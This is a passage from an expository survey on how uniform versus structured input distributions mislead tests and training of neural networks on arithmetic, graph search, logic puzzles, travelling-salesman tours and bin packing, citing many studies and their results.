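Later experiments confirm that a model can appear to calculate when it is only guessing if the integers are drawn uniformly. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained networks to recognize squarefree numbers, which are not divisible by any square above 1. The share of squarefree numbers is again 6/π², so always answering "squarefree" scores 60.8%. A network could do much better by checking for multiples of 4, 9, 25 and so on, so Lowry-Duda hid that information by giving the network only each number's remainders after division by the first 100 primes.

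The network scored 70.6%, and most of that comes from detecting whether a number is even. Only 40.5% of even numbers are squarefree, compared with 81.1% of odd numbers, so calling every odd number squarefree and every even number not squarefree is right 70.3% of the time. Checking for divisibility by 4, 9 and the other small squares would score about 97%. Lowry-Duda, paraphrasing the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, compares that result to "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding".

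*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) gives the clearest support for Charton on training distributions. The task is to compute a^b mod c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. The paper tests each network on inputs with evenly distributed answers. Training on uniform operands gave 13% accuracy, and balancing the answers raised this to 28%. Drawing a and b log-uniformly, which favors small numbers, gave 80% without balancing and 79% with it. Training on small numbers therefore accounted for practically all of the improvement in this task.

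Rebalancing can also do harm. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) studied the Collatz sequence, which replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 and an even one with n/2. The networks received an odd number and had to predict where the sequence would be after a run of k odd-number steps and the run of halvings that follows. Long runs are rare in uniform inputs because each extra step halves the probability. The network trained on numbers written in base 24 scored 99.7% but was never right when k was 11 or more, which happens for only 0.1% of inputs.

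Charton and Narayanan then made all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common in training. Accuracy collapsed for networks using odd bases, in one case from 89% to zero. Results for even bases were mixed, and they concluded that rebalancing at best doesn't help. That may be too strong for even bases, because they tested the networks only on the natural distribution, where better answers on long runs would barely change overall accuracy. The base-24 network still rose from 99.7% to 100%.

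Another way to make training easier is to simplify the inputs. For modular addition, which adds a list of numbers and takes the remainder after division by q, *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) included training lists that consist mostly of zeros. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) points out that a network can then do well in training and still make errors on the kind of lists that make up most of the test. With eight numbers and q = 113, 93% of uniformly drawn test lists contain no zeros. It also concedes that without some easier examples, training makes no progress with a practical amount of computing.

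Uniform sampling also rarely produces near-ties. Two four-digit numbers drawn uniformly share their first two digits only once in 90 draws on average. A program that compares just those two digits, and guesses when they match, picks the larger number about 99.4% of the time. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shattered Compositionality* that uniform sampling supplies too few of these hard cases. They instead balance the training data by how many leading digits the numbers share. Even then, networks trained to sort four numbers sometimes returned numbers that were not in the list, combining the first digits of one input with the last digits of another.

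Log-uniform sampling introduces its own bias into a test, toward short numbers. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), which describes a system of two linked language models, draws 95% of its operands log-uniformly up to 100 million and the rest uniformly, in both training and testing. Nearly half of the resulting operands are below 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 under uniform sampling. A system that could handle only short numbers would therefore get a substantial score on this test, though it would fail almost every problem with uniformly drawn operands.

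## Path finding and deduction on randomly generated graphs

Path-finding and deduction problems on random graphs seldom need a long search, just as uniformly drawn pairs of numbers seldom have a large common divisor. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. In a directed graph, a path can follow each link in only one direction.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without loops. The transformer reads a list of arrows, a start node and a goal node, and has to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. Such a path always exists. The task is also a simple form of deduction, because if each arrow from A to B stands for the rule "if A, then B", a path from the start to the goal proves that the start implies the goal. Training went much the same way when the researchers wrote the arrows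 as English sentences.

### How far ahead a program has to look

Take a graph with six arrows: A→B, B→D, D→G, A→C, C→E and E→F. The start is A and the goal is G, so the right answer is B. One step from A, a search reaches B and C, and neither is the goal. Two steps out, it reaches D and E. Only the third step reveals that G lies beyond B, so the graph has a lookahead of 3. In general,

lookahead = the smaller of (length of the path to the goal) and (length of the longest other path from the start)

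where the other path shares only the start with the path to the goal. Both lengths are 3 here. Without the arrow from C to E, the wrong branch would end after one step and the lookahead would be 1, because C would be a dead end and B the only choice left. An extra arrow from A straight to G would also reduce it to 1.

Many problems with a short lookahead need no real search. A program can check whether the start has an arrow to the goal and, if not, look for a node with an arrow from the start and another to the goal. This rule of thumb works whenever the goal is at most two steps away, but it fails on the six-arrow graph.

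In random graphs, the goal is usually within two steps of the start. The standard Erdős–Rényi model links each pair of nodes independently with the same probability. Suppose a graph has 26 nodes, each pair is linked with probability 0.3, and paths can follow links both ways. Two nodes have no direct link with probability 0.7. Each of the other 24 nodes links to both with probability 0.09, so the chance that none does is 0.91²⁴, or 10.4%. Multiplying 0.7 by 10.4% shows that 7.3% of pairs are more than two steps apart, and the rule of thumb finds a path for the other 93%. With 100 nodes and the same link probability, it fails for only about one pair in 15,000, so adding nodes at a fixed link probability makes the test easier.

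The hard part of NLGraph, a 2023 collection of graph questions for language models, uses graphs with at least 26 nodes and a link probability of at least 0.3. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues calculate in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) that the average lookahead in this part is at most about 1.8.

### Three ways to draw a graph

Saparov's group compared three input distributions. The naive one adapts the Erdős–Rényi model. It puts the nodes in order and gives each node between one and four incoming arrows from uniformly chosen earlier nodes. It then picks a random start and goal, and tries again if no path connects them. The researchers limited the number of arrows because dense graphs have even shorter lookaheads.

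The limit didn't help much. A backward step from node 40 lands on average near node 20, and the next one near node 10, so paths are short. A long lookahead also requires two long branches from the same start, one right and one wrong, with no shortcut to the goal. Each extra step of lookahead requires both branches to be longer, so lookaheads become exponentially rarer as they get longer. In 10 million naive graphs of 41 nodes, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2, and the researchers call values above 6 "astronomically unlikely".

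The star distribution guarantees a longer search. The start sits at the center, several chains of equal length lead outward, and the goal is at the end of one of them. But star graphs are very regular. Every node has exactly one incoming arrow except the start, which has none, so a program that works backward from the goal never has to choose between two arrows.

The balanced distribution lets the researchers choose the lookahead L, and they drew it uniformly. To build a graph, the generator:

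- lays down a chain of L arrows from the start to the goal
- adds one or more wrong branches from the start, each at least L arrows long
- may add a chain that leads into the start, so that the start isn't always the only node without an incoming arrow
- adds further nodes with up to three arrows in and three out, favoring nodes that already have many, so that the number of arrows at a node varies.

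Because the wrong branches are as long as the right one, a program can't rule them out early. The generator shuffles the node labels last, as in the naive distribution, so a node's label is unrelated to its position.

### What the networks learned

The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million graphs from each distribution and tested it on new graphs from all three. The longest possible lookahead in a graph of at most 41 nodes is 20, because the start node and two chains of 20 nodes use all 41.

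The network trained on naive graphs did badly at longer lookaheads, even at 5, which occurred in its training data. This weakness would barely lower an average score on naive graphs because so few of them need five steps. The star-trained network did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types of graph.

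A network trained only on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 also solved lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing longer. The researchers worked out why by disturbing parts of the networks and watching the effect. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so the distance covered can double from layer to layer. Six layers could in principle cover far more than 14 steps, but the network often merged smaller sets than it could have. Training did not reward larger merges, since the smaller ones were enough for 12 steps.

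The task stayed hard on larger graphs even with balanced data. With eight layers and a fixed amount of training, the share of runs that learned the task shrank toward zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training. The researchers also had networks write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another. This worked with only three layers, but the networks still had difficulty as the graphs grew.

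### The same logic puzzles, sampled two ways

An earlier study, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It introduced a class of puzzles called SimpleLogic. For example, a puzzle might state that Alice is kind and tired, that anyone kind and tired is quiet, and that anyone quiet is calm, then ask whether "Alice is calm" follows. It does, after two steps, so the puzzle has a reasoning depth of 2. The puzzles have 5 to 30 statements, up to four times as many rules, one to three conditions per rule, and depths from 0 to 6.

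Uniform sampling is useless here. With 30 statements there are more than 100,000 possible rules, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possible puzzles by about that much. More than 99.99% of uniformly drawn puzzles therefore have the maximum of 30 statements and 120 rules. The researchers used two other samplers:

- Rule-Priority picks the number of statements, rules and facts uniformly, fills in the puzzle at random and then works out the answer.
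- Label-Priority first decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with that decision.

Both sampling methods can produce every puzzle in the class, but with different probabilities. The researchers sampled 560,000 puzzles with each method, with equal numbers at every depth, and trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on part of each set. They also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every puzzle up to depth 10, which showed that the model could in principle solve the puzzles.

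| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
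| Both | Modified Label-Priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Guessing would score about 50%. If a model had learned to apply the rules, its accuracy would not depend on which sampler produced the puzzles. The last row is the strongest evidence against such learning, since the modified sampler differs from Label-Priority only in creating more alternative proofs.

The likely explanation is that simple counts, such as the number of rules, reveal much about the answer. A statement that follows from some rules still follows when more are added, so the answer is more often "true" in puzzles with many rules. In the Rule-Priority set, it is "true" for about half of the puzzles with 38 rules but for 92.7% of those with 80. More facts also make "true" more likely, while more conditions per rule make it less likely.

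To check whether BERT used such clues, the researchers discarded puzzles until the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. At depth 6, the BERT trained on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles was 88.3% accurate on these balanced puzzles, down from 95.5%. A BERT trained on the balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on Label-Priority puzzles of that depth, up from 57.3%, so removing this one clue left most of the errors.

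### Can anyone remove all the clues?

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that removing all such features is infeasible. Their argument has two parts. There are countless features, including combinations of simple ones and others too complex for a person to name. And the cost of removing several together rises steeply. Suppose that among puzzles with some feature, a share p have the more common answer. To keep the same number of these puzzles but make half of them have the rarer answer, the sampler has to draw

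0.5 / (1 − p)

times as many puzzles and throw most of them away. In the Rule-Priority set, 90.8% of puzzles with 15 facts are true, which requires about 5.5 times as many draws. Adding a narrow range for the average length of a rule raises the share to 97.5% and the cost to 20 times. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises them to 99.1% and about 56 times.

That calculation applies to filtering, but a generator doesn't have to filter. Filtering naive graphs for a lookahead of 12 would take an astronomical number of draws, whereas the balanced generator builds the chains directly. A similar method would work on SimpleLogic. The generator would write two questions for each set of facts and rules, one about a statement that follows and one about a statement that doesn't. The number of facts, the number of rules and their average length would then be the same for true and false answers,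 so neither these three clues nor any other feature that is independent of the question would help predict the answer. The method would exclude sets with so many rules that everything follows, and it would leave clues that depend on the question, such as how many rules lead to the statement asked about.

The form of the graph task also helps prevent shortcuts based on size. Answers in SimpleLogic are "true" or "false", and the size of a puzzle can hint at which is correct. In the graph task, the answer is one of the start node's neighbors, and when the labels are shuffled, the total number of arrows gives no hint about which one.

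However, the balanced graphs do not fully refute the argument. Their arrows correspond to rules with a single condition, while SimpleLogic rules can have three, so a proof may need several branches to succeed at once. The graph networks also trained on 883 million fresh examples, more than 1,500 times as many as BERT's 560,000, which may partly explain their better result. And a network that stops at 14 steps has not learned search in general. But the balanced graphs show that a network can learn a method that works across several distributions without anyone first identifying every clue.

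### When training produces the algorithm

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain more precisely why some training data leads to an algorithm and other data to a rule of thumb. They trained two-layer transformers to predict, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether any path joins them. The transformers got nearly every new random graph of 20 nodes entirely right. They got almost none right when the graph was made of two separate chains of 10 nodes, or two separate groups of 10 nodes with every pair in a group linked.

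One rule of thumb is that two nodes with many links are probably connected by a path. This is usually right in a random graph, because most well-linked nodes belong to one large cluster. But in a graph made of two separate, tightly linked groups, where every node has nine links, the rule wrongly predicts paths between the groups.

The two-layer network was large enough for the chains. The researchers proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L steps, and no more if the weights are nonnegative. Two layers can therefore handle nine steps, the length of a 10-node chain. The problem was that some training graphs had longer paths. The algorithm can't connect nodes more than nine steps apart, but counting links often gives the right answer for them, so training on these graphs strengthened that rule of thumb.

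The remedy was to train only on graphs whose connected nodes are at most nine steps apart. The same two-layer transformer then solved the separate chains and did better on the separate groups. The number of links surely still predicts connection in the remaining graphs, which is further evidence that not every clue has to be removed. The transformer learned the algorithm because it was right more often than the clue. In experiments with the simplified transformer, including a small share of graphs with overlong paths did no harm.

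Training only on easy graphs also failed. A one-layer network can handle paths of three steps, but it did not learn to do so when its training graphs had paths of at most two. The best training set included paths up to the longest the network could handle, but none longer.

A mix of difficulties also matters. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star graphs and trained each model on a single path length, rewarding only the right first node. They left out paths of length 2, where a model can name the node next to the goal. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to look five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, managed seven after seeing a few examples. All of these models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Models trained to write out a backward search from the goal solved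 20-step paths after 20 training updates.

Xu and colleagues point out that the balanced distribution includes short lookaheads, from which a network can build up to longer ones. A model trained only on six-step problems did no better than guessing, while some models trained on shorter paths could solve problems of up to eight steps. Uniformly distributed lookaheads thus test each length fairly and also give training an easier place to start.

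Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn a written-out depth-first search and apply it to new graphs. The proof assumes carefully chosen training data that treats all node labels alike, so it doesn't guarantee success on the graphs a random generator produces. They also proved that k layers, for k of at least 3, are enough to look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 129 steps for 10 layers. This means a network can represent such a search, but training may not find it.

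### Large language models

Large models that write out their reasoning do very well on ordinary random graphs. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini gave a valid path for 99% of NLGraph's hard connectivity problems and DeepSeek's R1 for 96%. They then built a benchmark, DeepRD, with lookaheads from 2 to 800. The reasoning models' accuracy dropped sharply at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and at shorter lookaheads when the starting node had more branches. The accuracy of every model they tested eventually fell to zero or near zero.

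Accuracy depended on whether the model had to give the whole path. In a second version of the task, which presents the graph as a proof in English, the model only had to name the next step. Accuracy settled near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, which is what guessing would give. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy, and its answers averaged fewer than 10 tokens (words or pieces of words).

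Much of the difficulty on long paths seems to lie in finding the right arrow in a long, shuffled list, so the collapse there does not prove that the models relied on a rule of thumb. The researchers read 20 attempts in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, and in 15 it had overlooked an arrow partway along the path. Models also failed on long chains with no branches, but were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the arrows in order.

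Whether it matters depends on the target distribution. In two collections of real-world graph data, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so most problems there are well within the models' reach. Mathematical proofs are more of a problem, because next-step accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, and half of the proofs in the NaturalProofs collection have at least 16 lines, although a line of a proof only roughly corresponds to a step in a graph.

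Newer benchmarks can still contain clues like those in SimpleLogic. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates short arguments and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. When the correct answer is "true" or "false", the statement or its opposite always appears in the argument. When it is "uncertain", the generator took the statement from elsewhere and less often added a phrase such as "the claim that ... holds true". A rule that uses these two clues and does no reasoning scores 79.6%, more than seven of the ten models tested. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8%, so the clues alone can't account for its result.

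Tran and Saparov (2026) designed the negative cases in *GraphNIAH* more carefully. They ask whether a chain of citations connects two scientific papers, using real citation data in a long text. Each text contains two separate groups of papers, sampled in the same way. The two papers come from the same group when the answer is "yes" and from different groups when it is "no", so the target paper always appears in the text. Long, false citation chains lead away from the relevant papers, like the wrong branches in a balanced graph.

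When a connecting path would run through 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". More reasoning effort did not reliably help. Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop searching before they reach the answer. If most of the test pairs had been unconnected, the models would have scored high by answering "no" in the same way.

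## Travelling-salesman tours through uniformly scattered points

In most of the graph tasks, any path to the goal is enough, but the travelling salesman problem requires the shortest closed tour that visits each city on a map once. Twenty cities allow about 61 quadrillion tours, and no known method finds the shortest one quickly on every large map. Courier companies face versions of this problem every day, and so do factories that drill holes in circuit boards.

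For about a decade, researchers have trained neural networks to produce short tours, mostly on cities drawn uniformly from the unit square, and they have usually tested the networks on such maps too. Uniform maps take very little computation to generate, and training can use millions of them. Once some groups had published results on uniform maps, others did the same so that readers could compare the solvers. A solver's score is its gap, the percentage by which its tours are longer than reference tours from conventional programs. Concorde finds the shortest tour and proves that it is the shortest, while LKH-3 usually comes very close but gives no proof.

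### A formula for the length

In 1959, Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley proved that the length of the shortest tour through n uniformly random cities in a square of area 1, divided by √n, converges to a constant as n grows. For a region of area A, this gives

length ≈ 0.7124 × √(n × A)

The exact value of the constant is unknown. *New Bounds for the Traveling Salesman Constant* (2013) cites simulations that put it at about 0.712. *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant* (Dong and Cao, 2026) recently narrowed the proven bounds to 0.6421 and 0.8810, which are still far apart.

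The square root comes from the spacing of the cities. *An Improved Lower Bound for the Traveling Salesman Constant* (2019) gives a simple argument. Every city has two links in a tour, so the tour can't be shorter than if both links led to the city's two nearest neighbors. With n uniform cities in a square of area 1, the nearest neighbor is on average 1/(2√n) away and the second nearest 3/(4√n). Two cities share each link, so each city accounts for half of these distances, and the tour is at least about

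n × ½ × (1/2 + 3/4) / √n = 0.625 × √n

Four times as many cities are half as far apart, so the tour only doubles in length.

For 1,000 addresses scattered over a town of 10 by 10 kilometers, n × A is 100,000 and the formula gives about 225 kilometers. To see how accurate it is, compare it with the averages that Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, report for the best conventional solvers on a square of area 1:

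| Cities | Formula | Average length | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15.93 | 16.55 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.53 | 23.12 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 71.24 | 71.78 | 0.8% |

The formula is short by about 0.6 whatever the number of cities. The shortfall comes from the square's border, where cities have neighbors on only one side. About √n cities lie close to the border, and each adds a detour proportional to 1/√n, so the total stays roughly constant. Adding 0.58 to the formula brings it within 0.3% of all three averages. Tour lengths on individual maps vary around the average, but the variation doesn't grow with n, so it matters less as the tour gets longer.

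If a benchmark required only the length of the shortest tour, a program could therefore pass easily on large uniform maps by counting the cities and applying the formula, without using their positions. But benchmarks for learned solvers require the order in which to visit the cities, which the formula doesn't give. The grader adds up the distances along the submitted tour, so a program can't pass by estimating the length.

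The formula also depends on the input distribution. If all the cities lie in one quarter of the square, A is 0.25 and the tour is about half as long as the formula predicts for the whole square.

### Edge predictions without a neural network

Uniform maps can still mislead a tester who requires complete tours. Xia and colleagues examined a popular group of solvers that work in two stages. First, a neural network produces a heatmap, which scores every pair of cities by how likely the shortest tour is to link them directly. Then Monte Carlo tree search starts from a random tour and repeatedly removes a few links and reconnects the pieces differently. It favors links with high scores, and it raises a link's score when adding it shortens the tour.

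The researchers replaced the neural network with a softmax of the distances, which they call SoftDist. If d(i, j) is the distance between cities i and j, then

score(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j)/τ) / (sum of e^(−d(i, k)/τ) over all cities k other than i)

The only adjustable number is τ, which sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The researchers tried a range of values on random maps and kept the one that gave the shortest tours, which was 0.0051 for 1,000 cities. With this value, a city's nearest neighbor scores nearly five times as high as its second nearest when both are at their average distances.

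The table shows the gaps for SoftDist, four learned heatmaps and an empty heatmap in which every pair has the same tiny score. The last column uses search settings from UTSP, one of the learned methods.

| Heatmap | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities | 1,000 cities, UTSP's search settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 0.51% | 1.18% | 2.77% | 1.56% |
| SoftDist | 1.44% | 2.20% | 3.13% | 1.73% |
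| Att-GCN | 1.64% | 2.37% | 3.80% | 1.58% |
| DIMES | 1.77% | 2.44% | 3.23% | 2.11% |
| UTSP | 3.41% | 4.40% | – | 1.65% |
| Empty | – | – | – | 1.85% |

With the usual search settings, SoftDist beat every learned heatmap except DIFUSCO's. DIFUSCO was trained on solved maps of each size and took 28.5 minutes to produce its heatmaps for the 10,000-city test, while SoftDist took less than a tenth of a second.

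Min, who helped develop UTSP, disputes the conclusion in *Comment on paper* (2024). Min points out that with its own search settings, UTSP has a gap of 1.65% on 1,000 cities, against 1.73% for SoftDist, in almost the same time. Min also objects that Xia and colleagues tuned τ but not the other methods. Both points are fair, and they rule out the broad claim that SoftDist beats learned heatmaps in general. But the empty heatmap's gap of 1.85% weakens Min's defense of UTSP, because it means UTSP's network improved the tours by only 0.2 percentage points over no prediction.

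The search program clearly contributes more to the quality of the tours than the heatmap does. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) tuned the program's settings separately for each heatmap, and on 1,000 cities the gap with an empty heatmap fell from 5.49% to 1.06%. LKH-3, which also improves tours by exchanging links, is still far better. Xia and colleagues gave it the same computing time, and on 1,000 cities its gap was about one twenty-fourth of SoftDist's.

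SoftDist differs from the shortcuts in KernelBench because its tours are valid and the grader measures their length exactly. The benchmark did not show whether the neural networks had learned anything about tours beyond linking cities that are close together.

### Why one distance scale is enough

Xia and colleagues attribute the networks' poor performance to their training, which rewards heatmaps that score well on a substitute measure, without involving the search program. They may well be right, but this doesn't explain why such a simple formula did well.

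Uniform points probably help because the cities are about equally dense everywhere. The typical spacing is 1/√n across the whole map, so one value of τ suits every city. The tuned values of 0.0066, 0.0051 and 0.0018 for 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cities support this explanation. They are all between 15% and 18% of 1/√n, so a programmer could have set τ approximately from the number of cities alone.

No single τ would suit every part of a clustered map. Suppose half the cities lie in 1% of the area. The spacing outside the cluster is then about ten times the spacing inside, so a τ chosen for the cluster would be ten times too small elsewhere. On uniform maps of 1,000 cities, a τ of 0.0020, about two-fifths of the best value, made the tours 63% longer. Too large a τ does less harm: on 10,000 cities, a value more than five times the best one made the tours only 3% longer. SoftDist might therefore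 handle moderate clustering if the tester chose τ for the sparse areas.

*Beyond the Heatmap* removes the problem with a small change, which is to score links by rank (nearest neighbor, second nearest and so on). Ranks don't depend on the spacing, so this heatmap has no τ to tune. With a well-tuned search, it matched or beat the learned heatmaps, and it still performed well on clustered maps and on TSPLIB, a standard collection of mostly real maps. Uniform points are only part of the explanation, since good tours mostly link near neighbors on other maps too. A network has to improve on that rule before its score is strong evidence of learning.

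### Real maps and clustered cities

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested solvers on maps from public collections and competitions, with an hour of computing time per map. LEHD, a neural network that builds a tour city by city, had a published gap of 0.72% on a standard uniform benchmark. Its gap was 10% on 29 TSPLIB maps with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and 77% on 19 harder maps with 10,000 to 10 million cities. On the same two sets, LKH-3's gaps were 0.03% and 2.9%.

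However, the 77% figure is poor evidence about uniform points. The harder maps are synthetic, and Feng and colleagues describe 1,000-city maps from the same source as uniform. They also count a failed run as a 100% gap, and LEHD can't finish a 10-million-city tour in an hour, so that result mainly shows that LEHD is too slow for huge maps.

The TSPLIB results are more informative because map size alone doesn't explain them. Feng and colleagues ran quick versions of the solvers on individual maps. DIFUSCO, trained on uniform maps of 10,000 cities, had a gap of 3.2% on a map of 15,112 cities but 30% on one of 14,051. Its gap was also much larger on a map of 1,400 cities (28%) than on one of 4,461 (3.5%).

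Li, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, separated the effect of layout from that of size. They first took a network trained on 50-city maps and tested it on full TSPLIB maps of up to 1,400 cities. Its gap rose with the number of cities (a correlation of 0.907). They then built 10,000 small maps, each from 50 random cities in a TSPLIB map, which kept the real layout but removed the difference in size. On the maps where the network did worst, large empty spaces separated the clusters. Some of its tours crossed themselves, which the shortest tour on a flat map never does.

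Its training had included uniform maps made harder by moving each city in the direction that increased the network's gap. But the median shift in a coordinate was only 0.023 in a unit square, so the harder maps still looked much like uniform ones.

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) found that two well-known solvers, AM and POMO, trained on uniform maps of 100 cities, follow a routine instead of adapting to the map. AM sweeps counterclockwise around its starting city and POMO clockwise, and both move back and forth between the edge and the middle of the map as they go. This routine works tolerably when cities are spread across the whole map. On clustered maps, it makes the tour leave a cluster before visiting all its cities and return later, which adds long trips across empty space.

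Not all learned solvers have this weakness. In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) trained solvers separately for each kind of 100-city map and compared their tours with LKH-3's. POMO had a gap of 0.14% on uniform maps and 3.39% on clustered ones. It had trained on clustered maps for the second test, so unfamiliar inputs don't fully explain its weakness. NeuOpt, which improves a finished tour step by step, had gaps of 0.30% and 0.32%.

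Newer solvers also do better on unfamiliar layouts. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports on networks of various sizes trained only on uniform 100-city maps. The larger networks had gaps below 1.3% on 1,000-city maps that were uniform, had a hole in them, or had cities pulled toward a point. The paper also reports tests on clustered maps, but its 1.3% claim doesn't cover them. *DualCert* (2026) describes a solver whose tours on clustered 1,000-city maps averaged 0.1% shorter than LKH-3's reference tours.

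Uniform tests can also make learned solvers look worse than they are. Thyssens and colleagues also tested solvers on vehicle routing, in which several vehicles with limited capacity serve customers from one depot. They trained and tested each learned solver on different selections from a fixed pool of 10,000 customers, much as a delivery company might have regular clients. SGBS, an extension of POMO with more search, found routes 4.2% shorter than those of HGS, a leading conventional program, when half the customers lay in clusters, but 3.0% longer when customers were scattered uniformly.

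A lead of 4.2% is surprisingly large for only 100 customers and 50 seconds of computing. LKH-3 came within 0.2% of HGS on the same problems, so for the lead to be real, both conventional programs would have had to miss much better routes by almost the same amount. A difference in how the researchers set up the programs might explain some of the lead.

### Testing on uniform inputs and training on them

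These results raise the questions of whether uniform inputs make a poor test and whether they make poor training data. A study of bin packing, in which a program must fit items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible, shows why the answers can differ. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing*, Aydın (2026) trained a neural network on lists of 50 items, with sizes drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 and a bin capacity of 100.

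Uniform lists were a poor test of this network. On 20 new uniform lists, the network and two other methods each used 26.20 bins on average. One was first-fit decreasing, a simple rule that sorts the items from largest to smallest and puts each in the first bin with room. The other was a genetic algorithm, which combines and modifies many packings in search of a better one.

The three methods differed widely on a family of problems whose best packing fills every bin completely with three items. The simple rule used 14.7% more bins than necessary, the network 11.9% and the genetic algorithm 4.1%.

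Yet the same uniform lists seemed to be good training data. Aydın also trained specialists, networks that saw only item sizes chosen to resemble one family of test problems. None of them beat the uniformly trained network:

- On the Scholl 2 family, the specialist used 14.17% more bins than necessary and the uniformly trained network 2.35%. The specialist did worse on 425 of the 480 problems and better on none.
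- On one class of the Scholl 1 family, the figures were 2.07% and 0.55%.
- On the Wäscher family, the two tied, but that specialist had trained on the same range of sizes as the uniform network.

Aydın suggests that uniform sizes expose a network to the widest variety of situations. This is plausible, since the specialists' sizes were mostly uniform over a narrower range. The Scholl 2 specialist, for example, was trained on no item larger than 63% of a bin.

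But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Aydın trained each network only once, so luck may have played a part. The Scholl 2 specialist also did much worse than first-fit decreasing, a simple sorting rule that used only 3.01% more bins than necessary. A network that does this badly on the problems it was trained for has probably learned badly, whatever its training data. The data also matched the family poorly, because its items filled about a third of a bin on average, while many problems in the family have five, seven or nine items per bin.

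Aydın's appendix compares uniform training with training on a mixture of distributions for 12 combinations of network type and learning method, and the results are more even. Mixed training did better in 7 of the 12 comparisons on the problems with three items per bin and in 4 of the 12 on Scholl 2. The comparisons used only 20 and 15 problems respectively, but they don't support a general advantage for uniform data.

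For tours, however, the clearest experiment on training favours clustered maps. When Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on them, it improved on all seven kinds of map they tested, including uniform ones. It still alternated between the edge and the middle, but now within one cluster at a time. Charton's GCD networks similarly did better on uniform pairs after training on log-uniform ones. Whether uniform data is good for training therefore seems to depend on the problem and the solver, and a tester can't tell from the test distribution.

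A test on a few structured problems can also mislead, though the case against uniform tests is stronger. When Aydın compared network designs on small samples from two structured families, a type called GIN did best. On the uniform lists, another type, GCN, did slightly better, with 26.20 bins against 26.37. GCN also did better on most of the nine families in the full benchmark of 1,615 problems.

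## Random logic formulas, and problems whose random inputs are hard

Computer scientists argued about misleading random inputs long before anyone trained a network to plan routes. Their argument concerned satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logic formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable, either plain or negated. Take this formula:

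(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c)

Setting all three variables to false satisfies the formula, because each clause contains a negated variable. With 50 variables there are about 1.1 quadrillion settings, and no known method is fast on every formula once clauses can have three literals. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that anyone can check a proposed setting quickly, and that a fast method for every formula would give fast methods for all other problems whose solutions are quick to check.

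That concerns only the worst case, so most formulas could still be easy. The dispute was over what one can infer about a program from its speed on random formulas.

### Goldberg's fast algorithm

The standard algorithm, DPLL (after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), sets one variable, simplifies the formula and moves on to the next. When every literal in a clause is false, DPLL goes back and tries the other value. It also looks for forced moves, such as making a clause's only remaining literal true.

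In 1979, Goldberg calculated how long DPLL takes on average when each literal enters each clause independently with a fixed probability. With m clauses and n variables, the average time grows no faster than m × n², which is very fast for an NP-complete problem. In *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (1997), Cook and Mitchell call Goldberg's analysis the first average-case analysis of satisfiability they know of.

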